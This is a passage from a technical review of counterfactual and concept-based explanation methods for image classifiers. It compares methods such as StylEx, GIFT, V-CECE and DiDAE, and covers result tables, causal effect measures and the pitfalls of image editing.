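|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 83.2% | 82.7% |
| Perceived age | 93.9% | 93.0% |
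| Cats or dogs | 25.0% | 15.7% |
| Species of wild cat | 66.7% | 18.9% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 91.2% | 58.2% |
| Retinal disease | 100% | 0% |

Adding the classifier made almost no difference for faces, but without it the generator produced only healthy retinas. This supports starting from the classifier, at least where the decisive details are small. Cats and dogs are a harder case because they differ in so many ways, and flipping 94% of those labels took 40 attributes. Volunteers could usually tell the top few attributes apart, but an explanation with 40 parts is hard to take in.

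### Optimising one image at a time

StylEx requires a new GAN for each classifier. In 2022, researchers began using diffusion models instead, and searching for a separate edit for each image. Classifiers rarely work well on a diffusion model's noisy intermediate images, and the methods differ mainly in how they deal with this.

DiME, DVCE and ACE all need access to the classifier's internals. DiME estimates the finished image at every step so that the classifier receives a clean image. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* reports that this takes around 1,800 steps for each counterfactual. DVCE, by Augustin and colleagues, guides a single run with the classifier's gradients, which show how its score would respond to small changes in the image. ACE passes those gradients through the diffusion model to filter out adversarial noise, then restores the original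 pixels wherever it can.

TIME, the method in *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, is a black-box method, meaning it uses only the classifier's predictions. It trains two new text embeddings, lists of numbers that represent text, for the image generator Stable Diffusion. One captures the general structure of the images, and the other captures what the classifier associates with a class. TIME then redraws an image using the embedding for the target class.

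Realistic output doesn't guarantee a good explanation. Bender and colleagues (2025) argue that a classifier's score can vary erratically even among realistic images, so a search restricted to such images may still end in an adversarial example. They consider it more important for an image to correctly reveal the features a classifier uses than to look good.

### One direction for a whole dataset

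Methods that explain each image separately don't show what the explanations have in common. In *Global Counterfactual Directions*, Sobieski and Biecek (2024) looked for a single change that would flip the classifier's label on every image in a dataset. They used a diffusion autoencoder, which splits an image into two codes. A short code *z*, typically 512 numbers, holds most of the content, and a much longer one holds small details such as the arrangement of individual hairs. Moving *z* in a fixed direction changes a face in a recognisable way, for example by adding a moustache.

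The search for a direction starts from one photograph *x*. It aims to reduce

$$L(\tilde{x}) = f(\tilde{x}) + \lambda \, s(x, \tilde{x})$$

where *x̃* is the edited image and *f* is the classifier's score, which is positive for the original label and negative for the other one. The term *s* measures how different the two images look, and λ sets how much that difference counts. The method has four steps:

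1. It makes many small random changes to *z*, draws the image for each and records *f* and *s*.
2. It trains a small network, the proxy, to predict *f* and *s* from *z*.
3. It computes the gradient of the predicted loss. This is possible because the proxy's internals are open, even though the classifier's are not. The opposite of the gradient is the direction in which the predicted loss falls fastest.
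4. It adds that direction to the code of any other photograph, tries a range of step sizes and keeps the best.

Sobieski and Biecek tested the method on DenseNet classifiers for two collections of celebrity portraits, CelebA and the sharper CelebA-HQ. One direction per classifier changed almost as many labels as methods that optimise every image separately and have full access to the classifier:

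| Method | Needs the classifier's internals | CelebA-HQ, age | CelebA-HQ, smile | CelebA, age | CelebA, smile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | yes | 97.0% | 97.0% | 99.0% | 97.2% |
| ACE | yes | 95.0% | 95.0% | 96.2% | 97.6% |
| TIME | no | 89.9% | 97.1% | 84.3% | 89.9% |
| Global direction | no | 96.0% | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.2% |

On chest X-rays, a single direction had a success rate of 91% for both pleural effusion and lung opacity, 89% for support devices, 78% for atelectasis (a collapsed part of the lung) and 75% for lung lesions.

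Finding the direction from a single image is less impressive than it sounds, because the autoencoder had already learned from a large collection of similar images. The method also queries the classifier again for each new photograph to choose the step size. Still, all of the direction's information about the classifier comes from variations on one photograph. The direction works on nearly every other face, which suggests that these classifiers respond to much the same change across faces, as a global explanation requires.

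The proxy also provides further, mutually perpendicular directions along which the predicted loss has the greatest curvature. For smiles on CelebA-HQ, the best three had success rates of 91%, 78% and 73%, and they altered the cheeks and mouth in different ways.

### Moving objects in a street scene

*OCTET* (Zemni, Chen and colleagues, 2023) applies the same approach to driving scenes. Unlike a portrait, which has one central subject, a driving scene has many objects, and the driving decision depends on these objects and their positions. The generator represents a street as 40 "blobs", each with layout parameters φ (position, scale, aspect ratio and rotation) and a list of numbers ψ for its appearance. During training, it learns without blob labels to use different blobs for different elements of the scene.

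To explain a decision, OCTET first finds the blobs that best reproduce the photograph. It then adjusts them until the classifier's decision changes, while it keeps the following distance from the original blobs (marked *q*) small:

$$L_{dist} = \sum_{k=1}^{40} \lVert \phi_k - \phi_k^q \rVert_1 + \lVert \psi_k - \psi_k^q \rVert_1$$

Adding up absolute differences favours solutions that leave most blobs unchanged. The user can restrict the search to positions, appearance or a chosen object.

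In one example, a DenseNet-121 classifier predicted that the car could move left. OCTET reversed the decision by moving the cars parked on the left closer. When Zemni and colleagues restricted the search to a yellow car, shifting that car to the left was enough, and when they restricted it to the road, OCTET added a double line. A plain list of concepts would miss the first two edits because it would contain "car" both before and after each one. STEEX, the only earlier counterfactual method that could handle such scenes, would also miss them because it keeps the layout fixed, and it requires a labelled outline of every object.

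In most of the settings Zemni and colleagues report, more than 90% of the edited scenes changed the classifier's decision. According to their conference slides, a user study also found the explanations helpful for anticipating failures. Unlike TIME, however, the method needs the classifier's gradients.

### Editing the representation instead of the picture

Another group of methods leaves the picture alone and changes the classifier's internal representation of it. These methods keep a vocabulary but let the classifier decide which words matter. Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2021), in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, use them to explain errors. For each concept, they need images with and without it, such as striped and plain objects. A simple classifier learns to separate the two sets inside the network, and the line at right angles to its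 boundary serves as the direction for "striped". The method then searches for a weight for each concept so that

$$f_{top}\big(f_{bottom}(x) + w \cdot V\big)$$

gives the correct label. Here *f*<sub>bottom</sub> stands for the layers that turn the image into a representation, *V* holds the concept directions, and *f*<sub>top</sub> turns the altered representation into a label. The weights *w* are the explanation. If "snow" has a large negative weight, for example, the classifier would have been right with less snow.

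Abid and colleagues also trained models on data with misleading regularities. They report that the method could identify the regularity behind a mistake from a single misclassified image. In two medical applications, clinicians confirmed the model biases it revealed.

But the directions depend heavily on the example images. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Counterfactual Explanation of Image Classifiers to Textual Concept Space*, computed the direction for "stripe" twice, from different random selections of 30 images with stripes and 30 without. The cosine similarity of the two directions was 0.73, where 1 would mean identical directions. Such differences were common across 170 concepts, and the resulting explanations ranked the concepts very differently. The direction for one concept can also reflect another concept that often appears with it. Most pictures of grass are green,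 and many of the pictures collected for "green" show grass. When Kim and colleagues asked what would turn a Granny Smith apple into a strawberry, Abid's method gave a large negative weight to "grass", although there was no grass in the picture.

Their alternative, CounTEX, takes the directions from text. It uses CLIP, a model that places images and sentences in a shared space, and subtracts the position of "a photo of object" from that of "a photo of striped object". Two small networks translate between the classifier's representation and CLIP's. For the apple, CounTEX correctly identified "green". It also found that a hippopotamus misclassified as a rhinoceros needed more "water" and less "field". When Kim and colleagues used an image generator to replace the background with water, the label changed to "hippopotamus". The likely cause was the training photographs, which mostly showed rhinoceroses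 in fields and often showed hippopotamuses in water.

The wider test is less convincing. For pairs of classes, Kim and colleagues checked whether CounTEX ranked attributes of the target class above those of the original class. It scored between 0.73 and 0.81 on six combinations of model and dataset, against 0.58 to 0.71 for Abid's method, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is a random one. But the reference answers came from attribute tables that people had compiled for each species. The test therefore measures agreement with how people tell the species apart, and if a classifier separated two species by their image backgrounds, a faithful explanation would score badly.

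CounTEX also shares the main limitation of a vocabulary, which is that someone has to supply the words, even though adding one takes almost no effort. *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) found that CounTEX gives many images nearly the same explanation. And even if altering the network's representation of an image changes the label, there may be no real photograph that would produce the altered representation.

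### Directions that mix several concepts

A drawback of abandoning the vocabulary is that someone has to say what changed. Sobieski and Biecek admit that it is difficult to name one attribute that their age direction affects in every image. It altered the skin and mouth area on one woman's face, but mainly the upper lip on two men. They suggest that the classifier may associate moustaches with older people. This interpretation of the images is plausible, but their method doesn't test it.

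They also computed the age direction from five different photographs. The average success rate was 96.4%, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points, yet the five directions changed the skin, eyes and chin in noticeably different ways. A user who saw only one could easily mistake its mix of changes for the only reason behind the classifier's decisions. A high success rate shows that an edit is enough to change the label, but not that every part of the edit contributes or that other edits wouldn't work equally well.

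The number of facial attributes that change along with the label roughly indicates how mixed the edits are. For age on CelebA-HQ, the global direction changed 4.5 attributes on average, compared with 2.1 for DiME and 1.5 for ACE. For smiles on CelebA, it changed slightly fewer than either of them. The amount of mixing therefore depends on the label, since age shows all over the face while a smile is mostly confined to the mouth.

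Sobieski and Biecek partly address this with a map of how much each altered pixel contributed to the change in the classifier's score. In one portrait, the edit that removed a smile also altered the hair clip, eyes and nose. The map attributed most of the change in score to the teeth and the tip of the nose, and almost none to the other alterations. This helps when the changes are in different places, but the map can't separate two changes to the same area of skin.

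Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, attribute the mixing of concepts to global methods taking the shortest route across the classifier's decision boundary. Their example is a classifier for blond hair. In CelebA, blond hair tends to occur with being female and wearing heavy makeup, and a classifier trained on such data may use all three. The shortest route then changes hair colour, gender and makeup at once.

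If the classifier uses all three cues, a direction that combines them describes it accurately. But someone who wants to repair the classifier has to know whether its answer would still change if only the gender changed.

### Separating the directions

To answer that, the researchers built DiDAE, which moves along one component at a time. It starts from a large pretrained image model such as CLIP and a "dictionary" of directions in that model's representation. The dictionary can come from labelled attributes or from the directions in which the representations vary most. It can also come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to describe each representation with only a few active components from a large set. An edit changes the representation *z* along a single direction *v*<sub>k</sub>:

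$$z' = z + (c'_k - c_k)\, v_k$$

Here *c*<sub>k</sub> is the component's current strength and *c′*<sub>k</sub> is its highest or lowest strength in a set of real images. A diffusion model then generates the edited image. Because each edit takes one calculation and one image generation, DiDAE produced about 48 counterfactuals per second on simple synthetic images, compared with 0.02 for the slowest gradient-based method.

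For their main test, the researchers deliberately trained classifiers on data with a misleading cue. On CelebA, gender predicted hair colour in 98% of the training images. They generated counterfactuals, sorted out those that had changed only the misleading cue, and retrained the classifier to give these the original label. The figures show how much of the classifier's remaining error this removed on balanced test images:

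| Method | Synthetic squares | CelebA, blond hair | Tumour images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion autoencoder, one direction | 0% | 5.0% | 12.5% |
| SCE, gradient search for each image | 90.6% | 23.4% | 22.2% |
| DiDAE | 77.0% | 35.5% | 35.0% |

SCE is the method from the 2025 paper by Bender and colleagues. DiDAE did better than SCE on faces, where the cues overlap, and worse on the squares, where they are in separate places. Its lead on the tumour images is uncertain, because its results varied by about 10 points between runs and SCE had only one run. DiDAE changed fewer labels than SCE on CelebA. Its flips carried over for 59% of images to the other models used as a check, compared with 97% for SCE. An edit to one component often leaves the other cues in place, and these may be enough to keep the original label.

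The comparison with global directions is less direct. Instead of running Sobieski and Biecek's method, the researchers used a plain diffusion autoencoder, on the grounds that both produce one direction per classifier. But Sobieski and Biecek compute additional directions from the proxy.

DiDAE can also search a whole dictionary for the components that a classifier uses. The researchers tried this on a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars, using a public dictionary of 6,144 components. They counted a flip only if the real classifier changed its answer on the finished picture and the intended component moved in the right direction. For a classifier of fireboats and lifeboats, a component named "hertfordshire" appeared to flip 309 labels when the researchers looked only at the representation, but only 4 of those flips passed this check. A water jet, which they had planted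 as a misleading cue, ranked first, with 92 of its 444 flips passing.

For the railway cars, the top components were "bin", "tracks" and "graffiti". Other researchers had already reported graffiti as a misleading cue for freight cars, but the tracks were new, and a list written in advance would probably have left them out. When the researchers retrained the classifier to ignore them, its average accuracy rose from 96.4% to 97.2%.

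The names, which a program had assigned, were a poor guide to what the edits changed. "Bin" altered the body of the railway car, which is a legitimate cue. "Tracks" meant a central view down a receding line, and the edits often removed the car. The first author judged from pairs of pictures which components were legitimate. DiDAE reduces the work of interpretation to one decision per component, but someone still has to make it. Bender and colleagues acknowledge that if a component doesn't match anything people recognise, its edits are reproducible but not interpretable. They also note that many of the railway edits changed the whole scene, so separate components don't guarantee small changes.

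Other researchers try to separate concepts in different ways. *Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Compositional Generative Models* proposes giving each object its own "slot" in the representation, so that an edit can target one object or part. In *DifCluE*, Jain, Sangroya and Vig (2025) look for subgroups within a class. They gave blond hair and fringes the same label, grouped the images by similarity, and used the two groups to find a direction for each hairstyle. The two kinds of edit were about as easy to tell apart as those of DISSECT, an earlier method (93% against 95%), and DifCluE can add directions without retraining its generator. But its directions come from groups of images, so they describe variety within the class and not necessarily what a particular classifier uses.

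C-VCE, the 2026 method mentioned above, again uses a vocabulary of named concepts. It builds a layer of labelled concepts, such as "smiling" or "young", into the diffusion model. The user switches a concept on or off, and a classifier's gradients determine which parts of the image may change. In a test that added smiles to CelebA portraits, C-VCE succeeded on 97.9% of images, compared with 99.8% for a version of DVCE. It altered the pixels about 31% less, and fewer of its images were so damaged that a face detector failed (2.4% against 3.8%). Each edit has a name from the start, but the method can only edit concepts that someone has labelled.

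The generator's tendencies can also hide the classifier's. When the researchers tried to add beards to women's faces, C-VCE succeeded on 1.3% of images and the version of DVCE on 74.8%. Bearded women are rare in CelebA, so C-VCE left the faces almost unchanged. The researchers regard this as being faithful to the data, but it is a drawback for someone checking a classifier. The low figure could suggest that the classifier hardly ever recognises a beard on a woman, when in most cases the edited image had no beard to recognise.

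## The case for carrying out each edit and asking the classifier again

A third group of researchers treats a proposed edit as a hypothesis until someone makes it in the image and reruns the classifier. StylEx and OCTET also rerun the classifier, but they search for any change that flips the label and leave people to name it afterwards. When the edit is named first, the test can show that it doesn't change the label. In the street scene, for example, removing the car left DenseNet's label at "stop".

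### Removing one object at a time

Computer mice usually appear next to keyboards and monitors, so a network could learn to detect a mouse by recognising desks. *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk* (Shetty, Schiele and Fritz, 2018) measured this kind of reliance on context by removing objects from COCO photographs. The researchers took an object's outline from the annotations, widened it slightly and deleted everything inside. An inpainting network, which fills in missing parts of an image, then painted plausible background over the hole. This network had no access to the classifier. It filled large holes poorly, so the researchers removed only objects that covered less than 30% of the picture.

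Their classifier gives each of 80 types of object a separate score, because a photograph can contain several. For one photograph of a keyboard and monitors, they compared two edited copies. The copy without the keyboard got a "keyboard" score of 4.67. The copy that kept the keyboard but lost the monitors got only 1.99. A classifier that recognises the object itself should satisfy

$$S_c(I - o) \;\ge\; S_c(I - c) \quad \text{for every other object } o \text{ in the image}$$

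where *S*<sub>c</sub> is the score for object *c*, and *I* − *c* is the image without it. The classifier broke this rule in 34% of cases. For computer mice the figure was 95%, even though the classifier was good at finding mice in ordinary photographs (an average precision of 0.88, where 1 is perfect). When the researchers added edited photographs to the training data and penalised violations directly, the overall figure fell to 25% and the figure for mice to 36%.

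They ran a similar test on a network that labels every pixel of a scene. Removing a car substantially changed how well the network marked out the road in 21% of images and the pavement in 22%, which could be catastrophic for a self-driving car. Other dependencies are harmless. Removing a plant often changed the label of its pot to "trash can", but an empty pot looks like one. The edit shows that the network depends on the removed object, but a person has to decide whether that dependence is acceptable.

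### Correlation and the causal concept effect

A global explanation has to summarise many images, which makes it easy to credit the wrong concept. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with bicycles. Suppose most training photographs of bicycles also show cars, but the classifier has learned to ignore the cars. Cars still go together with the label "bicycle" across the dataset, so a method that relies only on this association will list them as an explanation, an error due to confounding. Editing the cars out would expose the error, because the "bicycle" score would hardly change.

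The Athens group's retrieval methods can lead to the same mistake. If most bicycle photographs show cars, the edits that lead to a "bicycle" image will often add a car, whether or not the classifier relies on cars.

Goyal and colleagues therefore define the causal concept effect of a concept *C* on a classifier *f* as

$$\text{CaCE}(C, f) = \mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid do(C = 1)] - \mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid do(C = 0)]$$

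The first term is the classifier's average score when someone puts the concept into the images, and the second is the average when someone takes it out. The *do* notation, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality, distinguishes setting the concept from observing it. The definition assumes that one concept can change while all the others stay the same.

The simplest test used pictures of a single bar. A small network had to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, and 90% of the horizontal bars were red while 90% of the vertical ones were green. With enough training data, the network still ignored the colour. Recolouring a bar didn't change the prediction, so the causal effect of colour was zero. TCAV, a widely used method from 2018, checks whether moving the network's internal representation of an image in a concept's direction raises the score for a class. TCAV gave colour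 the highest possible importance, 1.0.

A second test used photographs of bathrooms and showers. The researchers pasted the same object in the same place and varied how often it appeared in each class during training. They could calculate the true effect because they controlled the pasting:

| Training images with the object (bathroom / shower) | True effect | Association only | TCAV | Generated pairs | Redrawn photographs |
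|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 99% / 50% | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| 95% / 5% | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.69 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.35 |

The last two columns cover cases where nobody controls how the images are produced. For these, the researchers trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a code and rebuilds it, with the class and the concept as extra inputs. They could then generate a pair of new images that differed only in the concept, or redraw an existing photograph with the concept switched.

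Estimates from generated pairs came close to the true effect, while association and TCAV overestimated it. Estimates from redrawn photographs were only about half the true effect when it was strong. In one version of the bar test, the estimate was 0.04 when the true effect was 0.39. Concept edits also start from an existing photograph, so a poor edit can make a classifier look much less dependent on a concept than it is.

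### V-CECE: one edit after another

V-CECE carries out the edits that the Athens group's earlier methods only listed. Spanos and colleagues built it from ready-made parts, and it needs only the classifier's answers:

1. It computes a set of edits as the earlier methods do, by comparing the image's concepts with those of the nearest image that has a different label.
2. It chooses one edit from the set.
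3. An object detector finds the relevant object, and a second model outlines it. The outline, slightly widened, becomes a mask.
4. A diffusion model, the inpainting version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, repaints the masked area.
5. The classifier labels the new picture.
6. If the label hasn't changed, V-CECE makes the next edit on the already edited picture. It stops at the flip or when it runs out of edits.

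Stopping early can shorten the explanation considerably. On Visual Genome, V-CECE usually needed two or three edits where the retrieval methods listed about twelve.

Spanos and colleagues write that applying the full set of edits guarantees a change of label. As with the earlier methods, the guarantee covers only the retrieved photograph. The repainted photograph may keep its original label, because giving a bedroom all the objects of a particular kitchen doesn't reproduce the photograph of that kitchen. On the driving scenes, V-CECE failed to change DenseNet's label for 11% to 15% of the images.

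Because V-CECE stops at the first flip, the order of the edits decides which ones it tests. The researchers tried three orders:

- **Local.** An LVLM looks at the current picture and the remaining edits and picks the most sensible next step. It sees the updated picture each time, because planning the whole sequence at once led to contradictions. The prompt warns it, for example, against laying a blanket on a couch that is due for removal.
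- **Global.** V-CECE computes edits for every image in the class and ranks them by an importance score like the earlier one for concepts. If "delete bed" comes first and the picture contains a bed, the bed goes first.
- **Local-global.** V-CECE uses only the edits proposed for this image but takes them in the global order.

The global ranking comes from comparisons between existing photographs, so confounding can affect it, as in the bicycle example. But a bad ranking does less harm here, because the method tests each edit on the classifier. It still leads to a longer sequence of edits and a more heavily altered picture.

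The sequence also doesn't show which edit was responsible. If the label flips at the third edit, the picture already contains the first two. The third might have been enough alone, or it might have worked only in combination with the earlier ones. To find out, someone would have to make only the third edit to the original photograph.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an LVLM, specifies the details of each repainting, such as putting a new pillow on the bed or replacing a lamp with the wall behind it. It is also one of the classifiers under test, so it labels images that follow its own specifications for a plausible scene, which could give it an advantage over DenseNet.

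### GIFT: testing general statements

V-CECE can test only the concepts in its annotations. *GIFT* (Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues, 2024) instead draws its hypotheses from the classifier and tests them once they are stated in ordinary language. It starts with a white-box search for influential changes, using OCTET for driving scenes and ACE for faces. The search produces pairs of images, one original and one altered, that the classifier labels differently. A vision-language model then describes how the images in each pair differ, for example that a red object became purple.

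A language model receives all these descriptions, together with the direction of each flip, and generates general statements such as "class 1 contains a red object". The classes are labeled only 0 and 1, so the model can't infer the answer from their names. It needs many pairs because a single pair is ambiguous. If a red metal ball turned brown, the classifier might be responding to red things, red metal things or brown things.

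Both models can invent details, so Zablocki and colleagues check the statements in two steps. First, another model looks for the concept in a set of images, and the researchers calculate how closely its presence goes with the label:

$$DI(c, y) = \frac{I(c; y)}{H(c)}$$

*H(c)* is the uncertainty about whether an image contains the concept, and *I(c; y)* is how much of that uncertainty disappears once the label is known. The result is 0 if the concept and the label are unrelated. This step takes little computation and removes the least promising statements. For the others, an image editor adds the concept to images that lack it and removes it from images that have it. The researchers then calculate the causal concept effect from the label changes and take its absolute value.

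GIFT was first tested on 12 classifiers trained on CLEVR scenes, each with a hidden rule such as "contains a yellow rubber object". The true rule ranked first in 11 cases. In the twelfth, where the rule was "red metal object", GIFT proposed "red object" (an effect of 43%) and "metal object" (12%). Combining the two by hand raised the effect to 62%. When the language model received a separate description of each image instead of descriptions of the changes between images, it proposed the true rule for only 4 of the 12 classifiers.

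These tests also indicate how reliable the editing is. The classifiers were at least 96% accurate, so adding or removing the decisive object should have flipped nearly every label, but the measured effects of the true rules ranged from 24% to 72%. Either many of the edits failed or the classifiers reacted oddly to edited pictures. The ranking still worked, but a 24% effect doesn't prove that the concept matters for only a quarter of the images.

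The driving test used a classifier with a planted fault. Its training data labelled every scene with vehicles on the left "cannot turn right". GIFT arrived at three main statements about what leads to that label:

| Concept | Association with the label | Effect of editing |
|---|---|---|
| Dense traffic | 7.7% | 51% |
| Dense traffic in the left lane | 10.3% | 45% |
| Dense traffic close to the car | 14.0% | 27% |

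Ranking by association alone would have put them in the opposite order. The planted fault came second, and "dense traffic" may have scored higher partly because it includes traffic on the left. GIFT did name the left lane as a possible influence, but someone still has to notice that cars there shouldn't prevent a right turn. When the researchers simply asked a language model what biases such a classifier might have, it listed general possibilities such as the time of day, the weather and the type of vehicle, but not the left lane.

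GIFT is still limited by its need to describe changes in words. In the CLEVR test, the program that wrote the descriptions wasn't trained to describe changes in shape or size, so the researchers used only rules about colour and material. In driving scenes, the descriptions were longer and included changes that weren't there, and the language model needed about 20 pairs to find the planted fault, compared with about three for a CLEVR rule. In a 2026 revision, Zablocki and colleagues changed the paper's title from a framework "for" faithful explanations to a framework "towards" them.

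### Sets of concepts

Some labels depend on several concepts at once, like those of the diseased leaf in the StylEx experiments, which changed only after three edits together. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, set out to list every minimal set of concepts behind a label. They define two kinds of set:

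- An *abductive explanation* is a minimal set of concepts that preserves the label even if one erases all the others.
- A *contrastive explanation* is a minimal set of concepts whose erasure changes the label while all the others stay.

"Minimal" means that every concept in the set is needed, so one image can have several minimal sets of different sizes. For some images correctly labelled "ship", keeping "harbour" was enough to preserve the label, which suggests that the classifier may recognise ships partly by their surroundings. For some images of deer, keeping "forest" was enough.

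Finding these sets by trial would take far too long. Confirming that a set preserves the label requires checking every combination of the remaining concepts, and 20 concepts have more than a million combinations. Canizales and colleagues assume that restoring an erased concept never makes the classifier abandon its original label. Under this assumption, if the classifier still gives that label with all the remaining concepts erased, it will also give it with any of them restored, so one test is enough.

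They report evidence for this assumption, but it could have exceptions. Suppose a classifier labels a junction "move" because a green arrow overrides a red light. Erasing both might leave the label as "move", but restoring only the red light could then change it to "stop".

One of their algorithms also uses the fact that every abductive explanation must share at least one concept with every contrastive one. If two such sets shared none, someone could keep every concept in the first and erase every concept in the second, and the label would have to both stay the same and change. The sets the algorithm has already found therefore narrow the search for the others.

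Concepts are erased in the classifier's internal representation. As in CounTEX, the concept directions are derived from text using CLIP. One of the three erasing methods searches for the representation closest to the original that is at right angles to every erased direction. The researchers tested their algorithms on three classifiers and two datasets. They report that a few short explanations covered most images with a given behaviour and also applied to new images.

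Working in the representation avoids repainting, but then nobody can check by eye that the harbour has gone and the ship is intact. Canizales and colleagues note that erasing one concept can, in practice, change the strength of others. The sets are therefore minimal only for a particular way of erasing, and a real photograph without a harbour might get a different label.

### Edits with consequences

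Changing one concept and nothing else can be unrealistic. If the person in a portrait were older, their hair might also be grey. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, therefore add a causal model of how the concepts influence one another in the world. They measure the *probability of sufficiency*:

$$P\big(\hat{y}_{do(z = z')} = \hat{y}' \;\big|\; z, \hat{y}\big)$$

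For an image with concept value *z* and label *ŷ*, the formula gives the probability that the label would have been *ŷ′* if someone had set the concept to *z′*. When the change could affect other concepts, the method generates an image for each possible outcome and weights the classifier's output for each image by the probability of that outcome.

When the researchers aged the woman in one portrait without adding grey hair or glasses, the classifier still labelled her "young". When they also added grey hair, glasses or both, it labelled her "old". According to their causal model, ageing her would also give her grey hair, glasses or both about one time in eight, so the probability of sufficiency was 0.121, whereas an analysis that treats the concepts as independent gives zero.

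Across all test portraits the classifier had labelled "young", adding grey hair had a 0.318 probability of changing the label to "old". The probability was 0.580 for men and 0.181 for women. Adding glasses had almost no effect (0.002), and removing makeup had none.

The researchers also compared their scores with TCAV's on an attractiveness classifier. For women, TCAV gave arched eyebrows a score of 0.995, but adding them changed the label from "not attractive" to "attractive" with a probability of only 0.034. The researchers suggest that concepts correlated with arched eyebrows inflated the TCAV score. The two scores also measure different things, since a concept can push almost every image slightly towards a label without changing the label of many of them.

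The result depends on the causal model, which data alone can't determine. Bjøru and colleagues used a language model to help choose the direction of each influence, and their causal model includes an influence of gender on smiling. They concede that this link may come from how the photographs were selected. If it does, the calculation would wrongly attribute an effect of that selection to gender.

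### When the edited image is not a fair test

All of these methods assume that the named change caused the new label. But an edit may also leave artifacts or make unintended changes, and the classifier may have reacted to those.

Spanos and colleagues object that edits made by earlier methods can mislead viewers. If Stable Diffusion adds a blob that resembles a bus, a viewer may conclude that buses influence the classifier, when the classifier may only have reacted to an unusual pattern of pixels. V-CECE also uses Stable Diffusion, and defects build up because it edits the same picture repeatedly. Volunteers judged about 60% of its images for DenseNet visually correct, compared with 81% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 30% for EfficientNet, another convolutional network. If the classifier changes its decision after six edits, it could therefore be responding to the sixth edit or to the accumulated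 defects.

Blanking out the object instead of repainting it leaves a grey rectangle in the photograph. The classifier wasn't trained on images like this, so it may respond to the rectangle rather than to the object's absence. This effect, called missingness bias, can make an unimportant object look important.

Adding objects can be just as disruptive. Shetty and colleagues describe a 2018 study, *The Elephant in the Room*, in which Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos put out-of-place objects into photographs and found that object detectors became unreliable. When Shetty and colleagues removed a small object such as a street sign, their network sometimes relabelled areas far from the edit. A network can depend on a distant object for a good reason, but it may also react to any disturbance, and one edited picture isn't enough to tell which happened.

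Image editors also change more than their instructions require. Bjøru and colleagues used StarGAN, a network that changes attributes such as hair colour in a portrait. It had learned age only as "young" or "old", so it tends to make every face typical of its category. A very young person comes out slightly older and someone nearly old comes out younger, even when the instruction concerns only their hair or glasses. The researchers warn that this unrequested change, rather than the requested one, may move an image across the decision boundary. They also acknowledge that the poorer quality of their grey-haired portraits may have contributed to the effect of grey hair.

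A comparison with GIFT shows why this matters. Both studies examined classifiers trained to tell young from old faces in CelebA:

| Edit | GIFT, causal concept effect | Bjøru and colleagues, probability of sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 10.5% | 0.2% |
| Grey hair | 4.5% | 31.8% |

The two studies disagree about which attribute matters more. This may reflect a real difference between the classifiers, since one was a DenseNet and the other a ResNet, both convolutional networks. The measures also differed, because GIFT included edits to faces labelled "old". The studies used different image editors too, and it is unclear from the published figures how much of the disagreement comes from them.

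### Making the test fairer

One remedy is to forbid changes outside a chosen region. Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, show what can happen without this restriction. To turn the label of a photographed bird from "jay" to "bulbul", a leading method altered the bird's head and feathers, the texture of the branch and even the copyright caption. Any of these might have changed the label. Their own method looks for a realistic image *x* that has the target label *y* and satisfies

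$$(1 - R) \odot x = (1 - R) \odot x^{*}$$

where *x*\* is the original, and *R* is 1 inside the region and 0 outside it. The condition forces every pixel outside the region to stay the same. With the region set to the head, the new label must result from changes to the head. In a second run, they restricted the changes to the body, and this also produced "bulbul". Each part was therefore enough by itself, which the unrestricted picture couldn't have shown.

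A user can draw the region by hand or have the method select it automatically. To do so, the method first uses an attribution method to score each pixel's importance to the classifier. It then divides the image into small squares and keeps those with the highest total scores, for example until they cover 5% of the image. For a photograph of a squirrel, this selected the head, whereas choosing the highest-scoring pixels individually gave scattered specks.

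The restriction shows where the decisive change is but not what it is, because new feathers may differ in colour, pattern and sharpness at once. The method also uses the classifier's gradients to guide the painting, so the edit might exploit a quirk of the classifier inside the region. V-CECE's masks offer a similar restriction without this risk, because its editor never receives the gradients.

Spanos and colleagues use an editor that has had no training on the driving data. An editor trained on that data could learn its biases and reproduce them. If cars in the training footage usually stop on grey days, such an editor might brighten the sky whenever it removes a car, and the label would flip because of the sky rather than the missing car. The researchers argue that any bias in a frozen, general-purpose editor is at least the same for every classifier they test.

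The same bias may not affect every classifier equally, though. DenseNet learned the task from driving footage, while the Claude models have seen a much wider variety of pictures and may tolerate repainted patches better. The researchers found that most of the conventional classifiers became less certain of their labels as the edits accumulated and that the decline was less visible in the LVLMs, which fits this suspicion. A frozen editor therefore prevents one kind of unfairness but can introduce another when the classifiers were trained on such different images.

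Control edits address the problem more directly. Goyal and colleagues borrowed two from causal research and applied them to a classifier of coloured digits. In the first, they changed a dummy mark that appeared on half the digits at random and should have no influence. The estimated effect was 0.003, close to the correct value of zero. In the second, they changed the digit itself, which should have a very large effect. The estimate was 0.152, against a maximum of about 0.2. They stress that failing these checks would suggest that the estimates are badly wrong, but passing them doesn't prove that other estimates are right.

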